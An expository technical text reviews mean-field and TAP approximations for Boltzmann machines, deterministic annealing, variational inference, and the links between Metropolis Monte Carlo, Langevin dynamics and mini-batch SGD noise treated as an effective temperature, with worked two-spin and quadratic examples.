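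The mean-field equations are m₁ = tanh(βJm₂) and m₂ = tanh(βJm₁). For βJ up to 1, their only solution is m₁ = m₂ = 0, so at βJ = 0.8 the approximation gives a correlation of 0, while the exact value is 0.66. At βJ = 2 there are two stable solutions, with both averages at +0.96 or both at −0.96. Their product, 0.92, is close to the exact correlation of 0.96, but the exact average of each spin is 0. The true system is equally likely to have both spins up or both down, and each mean-field solution covers only one of these modes. Its free energy is too high by 0.67T. An approximation that described one mode perfectly and missed an equally probable one would be too high by T ln 2, or 0.69T, so almost all of the error comes from the missing mode.

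These errors also affect learning. Suppose a two-spin machine with J = 0.8 and T = 1 generated the data, giving a clamped correlation of 0.66. If mean-field learning starts from a small weight, its estimate of the free correlation stays at zero until the false magnetisation appears, so it raises J past the correct value. With the biases fixed at zero, learning stops when the mean-field correlation m² reaches 0.66, at J ≈ 1.40. A real Boltzmann machine with that weight has a correlation of 0.89.

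Learning becomes unstable if the biases can change too. In *Mixture Representations for Inference and Learning in Boltzmann Machines*, Lawrence, Bishop and Jordan trained a network of two visible units on two copies of the pattern (+1, +1) and one of (−1, −1). The mean-field solution was in one mode, so the learning rule pushed the biases towards the other until the solution jumped across, then pushed them back, and the biases kept oscillating. With a weighted mixture of two independent-unit distributions for the free phase, learning became almost indistinguishable from exact learning.

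### The TAP correction

Part of the error comes from a feedback effect. If unit i is mostly on, it pulls its neighbour j towards a matching value. The average mⱼ then includes a response to unit i, and the mean-field equation feeds this response back to unit i as if it were independent evidence. In 1977 the physicists Thouless, Anderson and Palmer published equations for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass that subtract the echo:

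mᵢ = tanh(β(Σ Jᵢⱼmⱼ + hᵢ) − β²mᵢ Σ Jᵢⱼ²(1 − mⱼ²)).

The factor 1 − mⱼ² measures how easily unit j responds. A unit that is almost always on or almost always off hardly responds, so it sends back almost none of the influence it receives.

The same equation comes from expanding the free energy in powers of the couplings while holding the averages mᵢ fixed. The terms up to first order are the mean-field free energy, and the second-order term adds the TAP correction. In 1997, Kappen and Rodriguez's *Boltzmann Machine Learning Using Mean Field Theory and Linear Response Correction* combined this expansion with linear response, a better way to calculate correlations than multiplying mᵢ by mⱼ. In equilibrium, the correlation exceeds that product by the change in mᵢ per unit change in βhⱼ, which can be found by differentiating the equations. This requires inverting an N-by-N matrix, which takes time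 that grows as N³, whereas exact summation takes exponential time.

For the two spins, these formulas give the following correlations.

| βJ | Exact | Mean field, product m₁m₂ | Mean field, linear response | TAP, linear response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0 | 2.22 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.10 |

At weak coupling, linear response recovers most of the correlation and the TAP term halves the remaining error. At βJ = 0.8, plain linear response gives a correlation of 2.22, which is impossible because the correlation between two quantities that are always +1 or −1 cannot exceed 1. At βJ = 2, the TAP equations have only the solution m₁ = m₂ = 0, so the false magnetisation disappears, but the estimated correlation is far too small. Two strongly coupled spins are an unfair test of an expansion meant for many weak couplings, but they show how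 it fails.

Kappen and Rodriguez used a fairer test, spin glasses of ten fully connected neurons. Each had only 1,024 states, so they could compute the target distribution exactly. At each of a range of coupling strengths, they drew ten random sets of couplings, used each method to fit a Boltzmann machine to the target distribution for each set, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the fitted distribution. TAP was consistently better than plain mean field with linear response. TAP worked well for weak couplings but deteriorated beyond the strength at which the spin-glass phase begins, and the results varied greatly from one set of couplings to another. Exact learning reached a divergence of zero at every strength, so even the strongly coupled problems were learnable and the errors came from the approximations.

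### Where deterministic learning fails

Mean-field learning also had trouble with multiple hidden layers. In *Discovering high order features with mean field modules* (1989), Galland and Hinton trained a mean-field Boltzmann machine with three hidden layers on pairs of short binary patterns. In each pair, the second pattern was a copy of the first, shifted one place left or right. The network received two pairs with the same shift and had to fill in any one of the four patterns from the other three. Each half of the network handled one pair, and a single unit connected the halves, so that unit had to represent the direction of the shift. The learning rule failed on this task, although it had worked on problems with one hidden layer.

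Galland later traced such failures to the assumption that units are independent, which becomes unacceptably inaccurate when hidden units connect to other hidden units. The remedy he and Hinton had found in 1989 is consistent with this explanation. They separated the two halves, treated the free energy of each half as its output, and trained the halves to share as much information as possible. The hidden units in each half then connected only to clamped inputs. Given those inputs, the hidden units are independent, so the mean-field equations are exact and need no iteration. Both halves learned to detect the shift perfectly in ten sweeps through the 288 training cases.

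Salakhutdinov and Hinton give a more general reason, based on the sign of the error in the mean-field estimate of ln P(v). At T = 1, ln P(v) equals the free energy of the free machine minus that of the clamped machine. The mean-field approximation overestimates each free energy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the independent distribution to the true one. In the clamped phase, this error lowers the estimate of ln P(v), so learning that raises the estimate also tends to shrink the error by making the true distribution more nearly independent. In the free phase, the error raises the estimate, so learning can increase the estimate by making the approximation worse. They think this probably explains why mean-field learning of Boltzmann machines had so little success.

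### Annealing a smooth function

The mean-field free energy is also useful for optimisation, where accurate correlations don't matter. It is a smooth function of continuous variables. At high temperature T, the entropy term dominates and the function has a single minimum, near mᵢ = 0 for every unit. As T approaches zero, the entropy term vanishes and the minima move to points where every mᵢ is +1 or −1, which are states of the original problem.

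*Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties* (Hopfield, 1984) describes how the stable points of a network of amplifiers with smooth responses depend on the steepness of the response. This steepness corresponds to 1/T in the mean-field equations. When the response is very steep, the stable points match those of the original on-off network. As the steepness falls, they move inwards and disappear one at a time until only the one at zero remains.

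Mean-field annealing runs this process in reverse. It solves the equations at a high temperature, lowers T a little, solves them again starting from the previous solution, and continues until every mᵢ is close to +1 or −1, when the signs give the answer. No step is random, and the search at each temperature only goes downhill. The temperature changes the surface being searched, whereas in simulated annealing it sets how often the search goes uphill on a fixed energy surface. An ordinary descent method can therefore do the searching, such as gradient descent on F or Hopfield's circuit, which always goes downhill but not generally by the steepest route.

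*Mean field theory neural networks for feature recognition* (Peterson, 1991) reviews uses of mean-field methods for finding nearly optimal solutions. These methods have no counterpart to Hajek's guarantee, because the solution follows one minimum as that minimum moves and cannot leave it by chance. Ackley and colleagues had already warned that annealing will fail when the best solution lies in a deep, narrow and isolated minimum. Such a minimum has little influence on the free energy at high temperature, so it is also a problem for the deterministic method.

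Deterministic annealing extends the idea beyond networks of units. In clustering, for example, the task is to place a few centres so that every data point is near one. The method assigns each point to every centre with probabilities proportional to exp(−d²/T), where d is the distance, and moves each centre to the weighted average of its points. Suppose the data are the two points −1 and +1, and the two centres are at −y and +y. The point +1 belongs to the nearer centre with probability 1/(1 + exp(−4y/T)), and the weighted average gives

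y = tanh(2y/T).

This is the mean-field equation for two spins with J = 2. Above T = 2 both centres are at zero, and the method treats the data as one cluster. Below T = 2 the centres separate, reaching about ±0.96 at T = 1. The nonzero solution is a false magnetisation in the two-spin problem, but it is the correct answer here because the user wants a single solution.

### From mean field to variational inference

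The sign problem in the free phase comes from the partition function Z. Saul, Jaakkola and Jordan (1996), in *Mean Field Theory for Sigmoid Belief Networks*, applied mean-field theory to networks that have no Z. In these networks the connections run in one direction, and each unit switches on with a probability that depends on the units above it. Multiplying the probabilities of the units' states gives the probability of a complete state. The probabilities of all complete states automatically sum to one, so learning has no free phase.

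What remains hard is the sum over hidden states in P(v) = Σₕ P(h,v). For any distribution q over the hidden units,

ln P(v) ≥ Σₕ q(h) ln P(h,v) − Σₕ q(h) ln q(h).

The right side is minus the free energy of q, with −ln P(h,v) as the energy and T = 1. The gap between the two sides is therefore again the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the true distribution of the hidden units given v. Saul and colleagues chose q from the distributions in which the hidden units are independent, and alternated between improving q and improving the weights. Raising the bound either raises the true likelihood or narrows the gap. Choosing the best q from a manageable family is called variational inference.

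Saul and colleagues checked the bound on 10,000 random networks with 12 units, small enough for exact calculation. The error in ln P(v) averaged 1.6%, compared with a typical error of 22.6% from assuming that all visible patterns were equally likely. They then trained a 96-unit network for each digit on handwritten examples from the US Postal Service, and assigned each new image to the digit whose network gave the highest bound. The error rate was 4.6%, compared with 5.6% for back-propagation and 6.7% for nearest neighbour, which copies the label of the most similar training image. They acknowledged that the approximation must fail in some networks, because independent units cannot represent logical constraints or strong correlations.

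Salakhutdinov and Hinton later divided the work in the same way for Boltzmann machines. They used mean-field equations only in the clamped phase, where learning reduces the equations' error, and went back to random sampling in the free phase. After each change of the weights, they continued the sampling from its previous states instead of restarting it. This made it practical to train machines with several hidden layers and millions of weights on images of digits and three-dimensional objects.

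Few people train Boltzmann machines today, but the bound is still widely used. A variational autoencoder, a type of network that Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it from them. It trains on the same lower bound, and its q usually treats the numbers as independent, as in mean-field theory. One network computes the averages and spreads of q directly from the image, which avoids solving equations again for every example. Many image generators use such an autoencoder to compress pictures before a larger model works on them. Training an autoencoder of this type involves random samples, but q is simple enough that a computer can draw them in one step, without waiting for equilibrium.

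## When is gradient descent equivalent to a Monte Carlo search?

Gradient descent computes the direction in which the loss falls and moves the weights that way. The Metropolis algorithm, the classic Monte Carlo (random sampling) method, tries random changes and never computes a gradient. But it accepts changes that lower the loss a little more often than changes that raise it, and when the changes are small enough, this bias adds up to a step down the gradient.

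### The limit of small moves

Take a single weight w, and let g be the slope of the loss E at its current value. The algorithm proposes a change δ from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If σ is small, the loss changes by about gδ. A downhill proposal always succeeds, and an uphill one succeeds with probability exp(−gδ/T) ≈ 1 − gδ/T. If every proposal succeeded, left and right would cancel. The average move therefore comes entirely from the rejections, and equals the average of −gδ²/T over the uphill half of the proposals. That half accounts for half of the variance σ², so the average move is

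−(σ²/2T) g,

a gradient step with learning rate σ²/2T. Rejections are so rare that the variance of a move is still about σ². The Langevin equation, dw = −∇E dt + √(2T) dB, gives the same average and the same variance over a time dt = σ²/2T. So Metropolis with tiny moves follows Langevin dynamics, and the calculation works in the same way when many weights change at once.

The gradient step is tiny compared with the noise. With T = 1, g = 1 and σ = 0.01, a typical move is about 0.01 long, while the average move is only 0.00005 downhill. The accumulated noise grows as the square root of the number of moves, so the total downhill drift becomes as large only after about 40,000 moves.

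*On Sampling Methods and Annealing Algorithms* (Gelfand and Mitter, 1990) reports a proof of this limit for an algorithm that changes one randomly chosen coordinate at a time. The proof requires a bounded, smoothly varying gradient, and it also covers a temperature that falls over time. Accepting moves with probability 1/(1 + exp(ΔE/T)), as in the switching rule of the Boltzmann machine, leads to the same Langevin dynamics at half the speed.

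*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to neural networks and added the case of zero temperature, where the algorithm accepts a change only if the loss does not rise. The expansion above then fails, because gδ/T is no longer small. About half of the proposals succeed, and the average move points straight down the gradient with length σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, however steep the slope is. This is normalised gradient descent, which is related to the clipped gradient descent that programmers use to limit step length.

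At zero temperature, smaller moves make the noise negligible compared with the drift, so even a single run approaches the smooth path of normalised gradient descent. At a fixed positive temperature, smaller moves instead bring the run closer to Langevin dynamics, which is itself noisy.

### Tests on networks

Whitelam and colleagues trained a network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine curve. At zero temperature, individual Monte Carlo runs fluctuated around the path of normalised gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, averaging 100 runs gave almost the same network as gradient descent. Larger moves weakened the match, but moves somewhat too large for the equivalence could still train a network.

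The match was looser at T = 0.001, where individual runs looked little like gradient descent and only the average over 1,000 runs approximately followed it. Even an exact match between the average and gradient descent would be limited, because the average position follows the gradient averaged over all the runs. That average gradient equals the gradient at the average position only if the loss is close to quadratic over the region where the runs spread out. Suppose the loss has two equally deep valleys, at −1 and +1, and training starts at 0.1. Gradient descent ends at +1. At a positive temperature, given enough time, about half of the Monte Carlo runs end up in the left valley, so the average position is near zero, on the ridge between the valleys.

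In a follow-up study, *Training neural networks using Metropolis Monte Carlo and an adaptive variant*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2022) tested whether the method is useful for training. They compared zero-temperature Metropolis with plain gradient descent on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a network with 13,002 weights and all 60,000 training images at every step. After 100,000 steps, Metropolis classified about 95% of the test images correctly and gradient descent about 96%. Each Metropolis step requires running the network once on every image, which adds up to six billion evaluations over the whole run. Gradient descent needs the same number of evaluations plus a backward pass for each, so its steps take more computation, but it learned faster and worked with a wider range of step sizes.

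On the sine task, increasing the network from about 100 to about a million weights reduced the acceptance rate at a given loss by only a factor of about ten. A random change only needs to point slightly downhill overall, so it does not have to improve every weight. The acceptance rate fell much more sharply as the loss fell. In a rough calculation, the slope changes the loss by about σ|∇E|, up or down, while the curvature adds on average σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Near a minimum the gradient is small, so the curvature makes most moves uphill unless σ shrinks too, which may explain the sharper fall.

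Plain Metropolis failed when different parts of a network needed moves of different sizes. An adaptive version that adjusts its moves during training brought a standard image network with about 11 million weights to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, the same as gradient descent, but more slowly. It also trained a simple recurrent network to tell zeros from ones by reading 784 pixels in sequence. It reached 99.8% on this task, while gradient descent and Adam, a popular adaptive form of gradient descent, failed at every learning rate tested. The Monte Carlo method keeps moving at random until it finds a slope, even where the gradient is too small for gradient descent to make progress.

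### Adding noise to gradient descent

The equivalence also suggests starting from gradient descent and adding the noise deliberately. *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) does this to find out which settings of the weights are plausible given the data, instead of picking a single best one. The posterior distribution gives the probability of each setting given the data, which is proportional to the prior probability of the weights times the probability of the data given those weights. If E is minus the logarithm of that product, the posterior is the Boltzmann distribution at T = 1, and Langevin dynamics can sample from it. But every step needs the gradient on all N training examples.

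Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics replaces this gradient with an estimate ĝ from a mini-batch of n examples:

w ← w − (ε/2) ĝ(w) + η,

where η is normal noise with variance ε. Each step now has two sources of noise. The added noise has variance ε, while the error in the gradient, if its variance is V, contributes (ε/2)²V. Reducing ε therefore shrinks the mini-batch noise faster than the added noise. With V = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, the mini-batch noise is 2.5 times as large as the added noise, measured by variance. With ε = 0.00001, it is 40 times smaller.

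Welling and Teh let the step size ε fall towards zero, slowly enough that the sum of the steps is infinite but quickly enough that the sum of their squares is finite. Training starts out as ordinary stochastic gradient descent and gradually turns into sampling. They called this annealing the step size, but unlike simulated annealing, it keeps the target temperature at 1, because the variance of the added noise falls in proportion to the step.

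If the step size ε stops falling, the samples are slightly wrong. *A Divergence Bound for Hybrids of MCMC and Variational Inference* (2017) points out that a mini-batch gradient biases the stationary distribution even when the gradient is correct on average. For a quadratic loss with constant V and small steps, the weights have the variance expected at a temperature of about 1 + εV/4. In the example with ε = 0.00001, this is 1.025, which is close enough to 1 for many purposes. However, such small steps explore the posterior slowly. Welling and Teh estimated that, at a step size small enough for sampling, crossing the posterior takes on the order of N/n steps, or a full pass through the data. The method was therefore "not a silver bullet", though it was convenient.

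Their argument for convergence was informal, and their tests were small. In a model with two parameters and 100 data points, the method accurately recovered both peaks of the posterior, using mini-batches of one example and 10,000 passes through the data.

### Cooling the noise

To find a minimum instead of sampling, one can lower the temperature of the added noise. According to *Simulated Annealing Type Algorithms for Multivariate Optimization*, this continuous form of simulated annealing was first suggested by Grenander, and by Geman and Hwang, for image processing. Gelfand and Mitter (1990), in *Metropolis-type Annealing Algorithms for Global Optimization in IRd*, describe a theorem by Chiang, Hwang and Sheu that the probability of being close to a global minimum tends to 1 if the temperature at time t is C/(2 ln t) and C exceeds a constant that depends on the loss surface. This is the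 continuous counterpart of Hajek's theorem on logarithmic cooling.

Gelfand and Mitter proved a version for the separate steps that a computer has to take. The learning rate at step k is A/k, so the elapsed time after k steps is about A ln k. The temperature must fall as one over the logarithm of the time, so it falls as 1/ln(ln k). Between step 1,000 and step one billion, it drops by 36%.

The theorem still holds when the gradient has errors, including mini-batch noise, as long as their average tends to zero. But the loss must be smooth and keep rising steeply far from the origin, so that the weights cannot drift away. The loss of a network with saturating units can level off at large weights, and the usual remedy is a penalty on the size of the weights. Gelfand and Mitter also rewrote a Metropolis algorithm with falling temperature as noisy gradient descent, which extended the guarantee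 to that algorithm. They suggested neural network training as an application but warned that convergence would be slow.

Later theorems give bounds for a finite running time at a fixed temperature. Many are proved by showing first that the weights approach the Boltzmann distribution, and then that this distribution favours low losses. A well-known bound of this kind, by Raginsky and colleagues, worsens exponentially as the temperature falls. This is hard to avoid on a general loss surface because the time to cross a barrier of height h grows roughly as exp(h/T).

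### A guarantee from the second law

Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, avoided this problem by not waiting for equilibrium. They studied Langevin dynamics from normally distributed initial weights, with a penalty on large weights that matches the initial distribution. Up to a constant, the free energy is then

F = (average loss) + T × KL(p‖p₀),

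where p is the current distribution of the weights, p₀ is the initial one, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second law of thermodynamics, in this setting, states that F never increases. At the start the divergence is zero and F equals the average initial loss. Since the loss cannot be negative, T × KL(p‖p₀) can never exceed that initial value. Noise therefore limits how far the distribution can move, and a higher temperature gives a tighter limit. Individual weights can still travel a long way.

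Tsipory and colleagues use a stronger inequality of the same type, which controls rare events. In a very wide random network, the training examples almost always pull the weights in directions different enough that the gradient cannot vanish while the loss is above zero. The smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel matrix measures this property. Networks without this property are exponentially rare at the start of training, and the inequality implies that they remain rare throughout. The average loss therefore falls exponentially towards a floor, at a rate that does not depend on the temperature.

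The theorem applies to networks of finite width, unlike the theory of mean-field Langevin dynamics, but the widths are enormous. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they grow as n² for one hidden layer and n³ for deeper networks, where n is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, a network with one hidden layer would need about a million units, and a deeper network would need about a billion in every layer. Existing proofs for gradient descent without noise require fewer units, so the theorem is not evidence that noise makes smaller networks trainable. "Global convergence" here means that the loss reaches a floor, which a low enough temperature and a large enough width can make as small as desired. For one hidden layer, switching the noise off after a suitable time leads to zero loss with high probability. Gradual cooling and weight-dependent noise, which mini-batches produce,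 remain open problems.

The team's experiments on a small network agreed with part of the theory. The loss levelled off at a value proportional to the temperature. The network's gradients changed direction substantially during training, so the weights had not stayed near their starting point.

### Recovering a hidden colouring

All these results concern noise that the user adds. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-like relaxation is equivalent to Metropolis dynamics in discrete optimization* (Angelini, Cavaliere and colleagues, 2023) tests whether noise from mini-batches can have the same effect, using a problem called planted colouring. Someone secretly gives each point of a graph one of five colours, then adds random links only between points of different colours. The task is to recover the colouring from the links alone. The energy is the number of links between points of the same colour, so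 the hidden colouring has energy zero.

The Metropolis algorithm picks a point, proposes a new colour for it, and accepts or rejects the change by the usual rule at temperature T. With an average of 19 links per point, it recovers the hidden colouring in large graphs only for T between about 0.454 and 0.491. Above this range, the colours stay disordered and carry no information about the hidden colouring. Below it, the search gets stuck in glassy states, which are local minima unrelated to the hidden colouring.

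For each proposal, the mini-batch search draws a random fraction B of all the links and accepts the new colour if the energy of those links does not rise. The search has no temperature parameter, and with B = 1 it is the Metropolis algorithm at zero temperature. On a graph with 10,000 points, it found the hidden colouring at B = 0.90 but failed at 0.86 and 0.95. In the successful run, the energy stayed on a plateau for about 8,000 sweeps through the graph and then dropped suddenly.

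To compare the two methods, Angelini and colleagues paired each temperature with the batch fraction that gave a plateau of the same energy.

| Metropolis temperature T | Batch fraction B | Outcome for both methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.635 | 0.87 | Disordered |
| 0.49 | 0.92 | Hidden colouring found |
| 0.47 | 0.928 | Hidden colouring found |
| 0.40 | 0.95 | Trapped in glassy states |

They fitted only the height of the plateau, but the rest of the behaviour matched. The energy fell along nearly the same curve, and the time until the sudden drop had almost the same average and spread for graphs of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 points. In the glassy range, both methods slowed with age in the same way. The agreement is impressive because much of this behaviour happens far from equilibrium, where it cannot be predicted from the Boltzmann distribution.

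The pairs also imply that the successful run at B = 0.90 corresponds to a temperature above 0.49, where recovery should fail in a very large graph. The graph's modest size probably explains the success. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) had earlier studied the same problem in *Limits and performances of algorithms based on simulated annealing* and found that the upper temperature limit is considerably higher in small graphs.

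The two methods are not identical, since the mini-batch search breaks detailed balance. With B = 0.92, the search accepts a change of colour that spoils one link and repairs none only if the mini-batch misses that link, which happens with probability 0.08. It always accepts the reverse change. By the Boltzmann formula, the ratio of these two probabilities corresponds to T ≈ 0.40. A change that spoils two links and repairs one raises the energy by the same amount, but its ratio is 0.14, which corresponds to T ≈ 0.51, so no single temperature fits both changes. Angelini and colleagues averaged over all possible kinds of move and obtained values close to the temperatures in their matched pairs. This makes the match near equilibrium plausible, but they had no explanation for the match far from equilibrium.

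Neither method can recover the colouring in large graphs with fewer than 18 links per point on average. Belief propagation, a message-passing method in which neighbouring points repeatedly exchange probabilities for their colours, needs only 16. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi traced the gap to glassy states, which below 18 links per point appear at a higher temperature than the one at which the disordered state gives way to the hidden colouring. A slowly cooled search therefore gets stuck in the glassy states first, while belief propagation is unaffected by them. Annealing several copies of the graph together, with a weak attraction between their colourings, lowered the threshold to about 16. With 17 links per point, two coupled copies found the colouring in nine graphs out of ten, while a single copy failed every time. These thresholds hold for large graphs. At 17 links per point, ordinary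 annealing failed with 100,000 points but succeeded with 1,000 and 10,000, so a small experiment could easily have missed the limit.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to neural networks. The mini-batch search changes one discrete variable at a time and computes no gradient. Angelini and colleagues did not test continuous variables or dense problems, in which every variable interacts with many others, as the weights of a network do. The best batches contained about 90% of the data, while a typical mini-batch in deep learning contains a tiny fraction of the training set. Angelini and colleagues expect the best fraction to be much lower in dense problems.

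The noise also differs at a perfect solution. When the colouring search reaches the hidden colouring, it can still accept a bad change if the mini-batch misses the links that the change would spoil. It therefore keeps fluctuating, as Metropolis does at a positive temperature. SGD on an overparameterised network stops at a perfect fit because the mini-batch noise vanishes there.

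## Does mini-batch noise act like a temperature?

In the colouring problem, searching with a random subset of the links had almost the same effect as raising the temperature. For neural networks, the usual way to argue that mini-batch noise acts like a temperature is to compare a run of small SGD steps with Langevin dynamics.

### The diffusion approximation

An SGD step changes the weights w to w − ηĝ, where η is the learning rate and ĝ is the average gradient of b randomly chosen examples. Let g be the gradient on all the data and C the covariance matrix of single-example gradients. The diagonal entries of C are the variances of the gradient in each weight, and the other entries describe how the gradients in different weights vary together. Averaging over b examples divides the covariance by b, so the change in w has mean −ηg and covariance η²C/b.

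Now let each step take a time η. A short time dt contains dt/η steps, which together have mean −g dt and covariance (η/b)C dt. If the steps are small and their sum is roughly normal, SGD follows

dw = −∇L dt + √(η/b) C^½ dB.

This is the diffusion approximation. In the Langevin equation the noise term is √(2T) dB. The two equations match if C is the same number c in every direction and at every setting of the weights, and then

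**T = ηc / (2b).**

This is the effective temperature, which stays the same if the learning rate and the batch size are both doubled. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) write in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that the stationary distribution in such special cases is the Boltzmann distribution.

Many papers drop the gradient variance c and call η/b or η/(2b) the temperature. *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference* (Chaudhari and Soatto, 2017) uses η/(2b) and leaves everything else in C. If a mini-batch cannot contain the same example twice, the temperature is multiplied by 1 − b/P, where P is the number of training examples, so it is zero when the batch is the whole training set. According to Huang and Deng, carrying over a fraction m of each step into the next (momentum) multiplies the temperature by 1/(1 − m).

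Mignacco and Urbani (2021), in *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, object that the derivation sends the learning rate η to zero in the motion but keeps it finite in the noise. If η goes to zero at a fixed batch size, the noise disappears and only gradient descent remains. The equation is therefore an approximation for small but nonzero learning rates.

In the example with losses (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)²/2, the Boltzmann approximation is accurate when η is small. The two gradients are w − 1 and w + 1, so their variance is 1 at every w, and with one example per batch T = η/2. The Boltzmann distribution is then normal with variance η/2. In the actual process, each step multiplies w by 1 − η and then adds or subtracts η, which gives a variance of η/(2 − η). At η = 0.1 the approximation gives a variance of 0.050, and the exact value is 0.053. At η = 0.5 the weight ends up spread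 evenly between −1 and +1 with variance 0.33, while the approximation predicts a normal distribution with variance 0.25. At η = 1 the weight is always at −1 or +1, the minimum of the most recent example's loss.

### Noise that differs between directions

Real networks have many weights, and their noise is far from equal in all directions. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out what happens near a minimum. They made four assumptions: the mini-batch noise is normal, its covariance is constant over the region the weights visit, the steps are small enough for the diffusion approximation, and the loss is a quadratic bowl. The stationary distribution is then normal, and its covariance Σ satisfies

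ΣA + AΣ = (η/b) C,

where A is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. When A and C have the same principal axes, the equation splits into one formula for each axis:

σᵢ² = ηcᵢ / (2bλᵢ).

The variance of the weights along direction i is proportional to the noise cᵢ divided by the curvature λᵢ. The table shows three cases for a bowl with one shallow and one steep direction, using η/(2b) = 0.001.

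| Noise in each direction | Variance where curvature is 1 | Variance where curvature is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (1 and 1) | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Proportional to curvature (1 and 100) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Proportional to curvature squared (1 and 10,000) | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Only the first row describes a Boltzmann distribution in the loss. In a Boltzmann distribution, curvature times variance equals T in every direction. In the second row, this product is 0.001 in the shallow direction and 0.1 in the steep one, so the effective temperature is 100 times as high in the steep direction.

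The second row is the most realistic of the three as a first guess. Suppose the loss on one example is r²/2, where r is the error in the network's output. The gradient of this loss is r times the gradient of the output, so the noise covariance C is roughly the average of r² times the outer product of output gradients. The Hessian is roughly the same average without the r² factor. If the errors are unrelated to the output gradients, C is approximately 2L times the Hessian. Huang and Deng describe this alignment between C and the Hessian in more general terms and warn that it can be a poor approximation in practice.

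The factor 2L also makes the noise depend on position, since it shrinks as the loss falls. In one dimension the diffusion equation can still be solved:

p(w) ∝ (1/c(w)) exp(−(2b/η) ∫ L′(w)/c(w) dw).

With constant c, this is the Boltzmann distribution. With c = kL, where k is a constant, the integral is a logarithm and p ∝ L^(−1−2b/(ηk)), a power of the loss instead of an exponential. Doubling the loss then divides p by the same factor whether the loss starts at 0.1 or at 10.

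Mandt and colleagues wanted to sample from the posterior, so they used the formula for Σ to choose a constant learning rate that brings the distribution of SGD as close to the posterior as possible. This did not require a Boltzmann distribution in the loss itself. For a convex statistical model with one minimum, the four assumptions are reasonable once the weights are near that minimum. A deep network has many nearly flat directions, so the assumption that the loss is shaped like a bowl is the doubtful one.

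### Persistent currents

Chaudhari and Soatto studied what SGD minimises when the noise differs between directions. They defined a new energy Φ(w) = −T ln p(w), where p is the stationary distribution and T = η/(2b). SGD lowers the free energy, the average of Φ minus T times the entropy, until it reaches a minimum. This holds almost by definition, since any positive distribution is a Boltzmann distribution for some energy. They also proved that, under their assumptions, Φ is the training loss only if the noise is equal in all directions. If it isn't, the most probable weights need not be at a minimum of the loss.

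Unequal noise can also keep the weights circulating after their distribution has stopped changing. Suppose the loss is w₁²/2 + 3w₂²/2 and every random kick moves both weights by the same amount. A kick moves the weights out along the diagonal. Because w₂ then returns three times as fast as w₁, the weights first approach the w₁ axis and then move along it towards zero. A kick in the opposite direction produces the same path rotated by half a turn. The average motion is therefore a steady clockwise current around the minimum, like the current in the system that steps around a ring of three states. This current breaks detailed balance, and physicists call the result a non-equilibrium steady state.

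The current in this example arises because the axes of the noise don't line up with the axes of the bowl. If the kicks in w₁ and w₂ were independent, each weight would be in equilibrium at its own temperature and nothing would circulate, however unequal the noise. Chaudhari and Soatto attribute the currents to unequal noise in general, which is too broad for a quadratic bowl. In a deep network, though, the two sets of axes need not coincide exactly over a whole region.

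Their measurements show clearly that the noise is unequal across directions. In small image classifiers trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small colour photographs, the noise covariance matrix had a rank between 0.3% and 2% of its dimension, so more than 98% of directions had practically no noise. The spectrum of the matrix hardly changed between 20% and 100% of training, which supports treating C as constant, though C cannot stay constant all the way to a perfect fit.

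The evidence for circulation is weaker. Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small fully connected network on digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded the weights after each one. They held the learning rate at 0.001 after the first 1,000 epochs. The changes between epochs oscillated slowly, the weights stayed correlated over long periods, and the size of the full gradient fell only by a factor of about three. Independent random steps around a minimum would not produce this behavior. But slow drift along nearly flat directions would also produce long correlations, and the oscillations appeared as broad features in the spectrum rather than the sharp peaks of a regular cycle. Chaudhari and Soatto also illustrated weights circling a saddle point, but they had added the rotating force by hand.

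### Steps of finite size

*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) objects to the diffusion approximation itself. In Langevin dynamics, outside forces kick a particle that moves on a fixed surface. In SGD, the surface changes at every step because each mini-batch has its own loss, and the motion on that surface is deterministic. The difference matters when steps are large.

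Their one-dimensional model has the mini-batch loss Gw + Hw²/2. The slope G and the curvature H are independent normal random numbers, drawn afresh at each step. G has mean 0 and variance d, and H has mean λ and variance Γ. One step is

w ← (1 − ηH)w − ηG.

Squaring and averaging gives the new variance V′ in terms of the old variance V:

V′ = (1 − 2ηλ + η²λ² + η²Γ)V + η²d.

Setting V′ = V gives the stationary variance for SGD:

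V = ηd / (2λ − ηλ² − ηΓ).

The diffusion approximation leaves out the term η²λ²V, which comes from the square of the average step, so it gives V = ηd/(2λ − ηΓ). With η = 0.5, λ = 1 and Γ = 2, the true variance is d, but the diffusion formula gives d/2. With Γ = 3.2, the formula gives a steady variance of 1.25d, but the true variance grows by about 5% at every step.

These settings are extreme, since a curvature with mean 1 and variance 2 is negative for almost a quarter of mini-batches. At a learning rate of 0.05, with Γ = 2, the two formulas differ by less than 3%. Adding the square of the average gradient to the noise can also repair the diffusion equation in this model. The objection therefore shows that the approximation can be qualitatively wrong for large steps, but does not refute it for small ones. Large steps matter because practitioners often choose the largest learning rate at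 which training remains stable.

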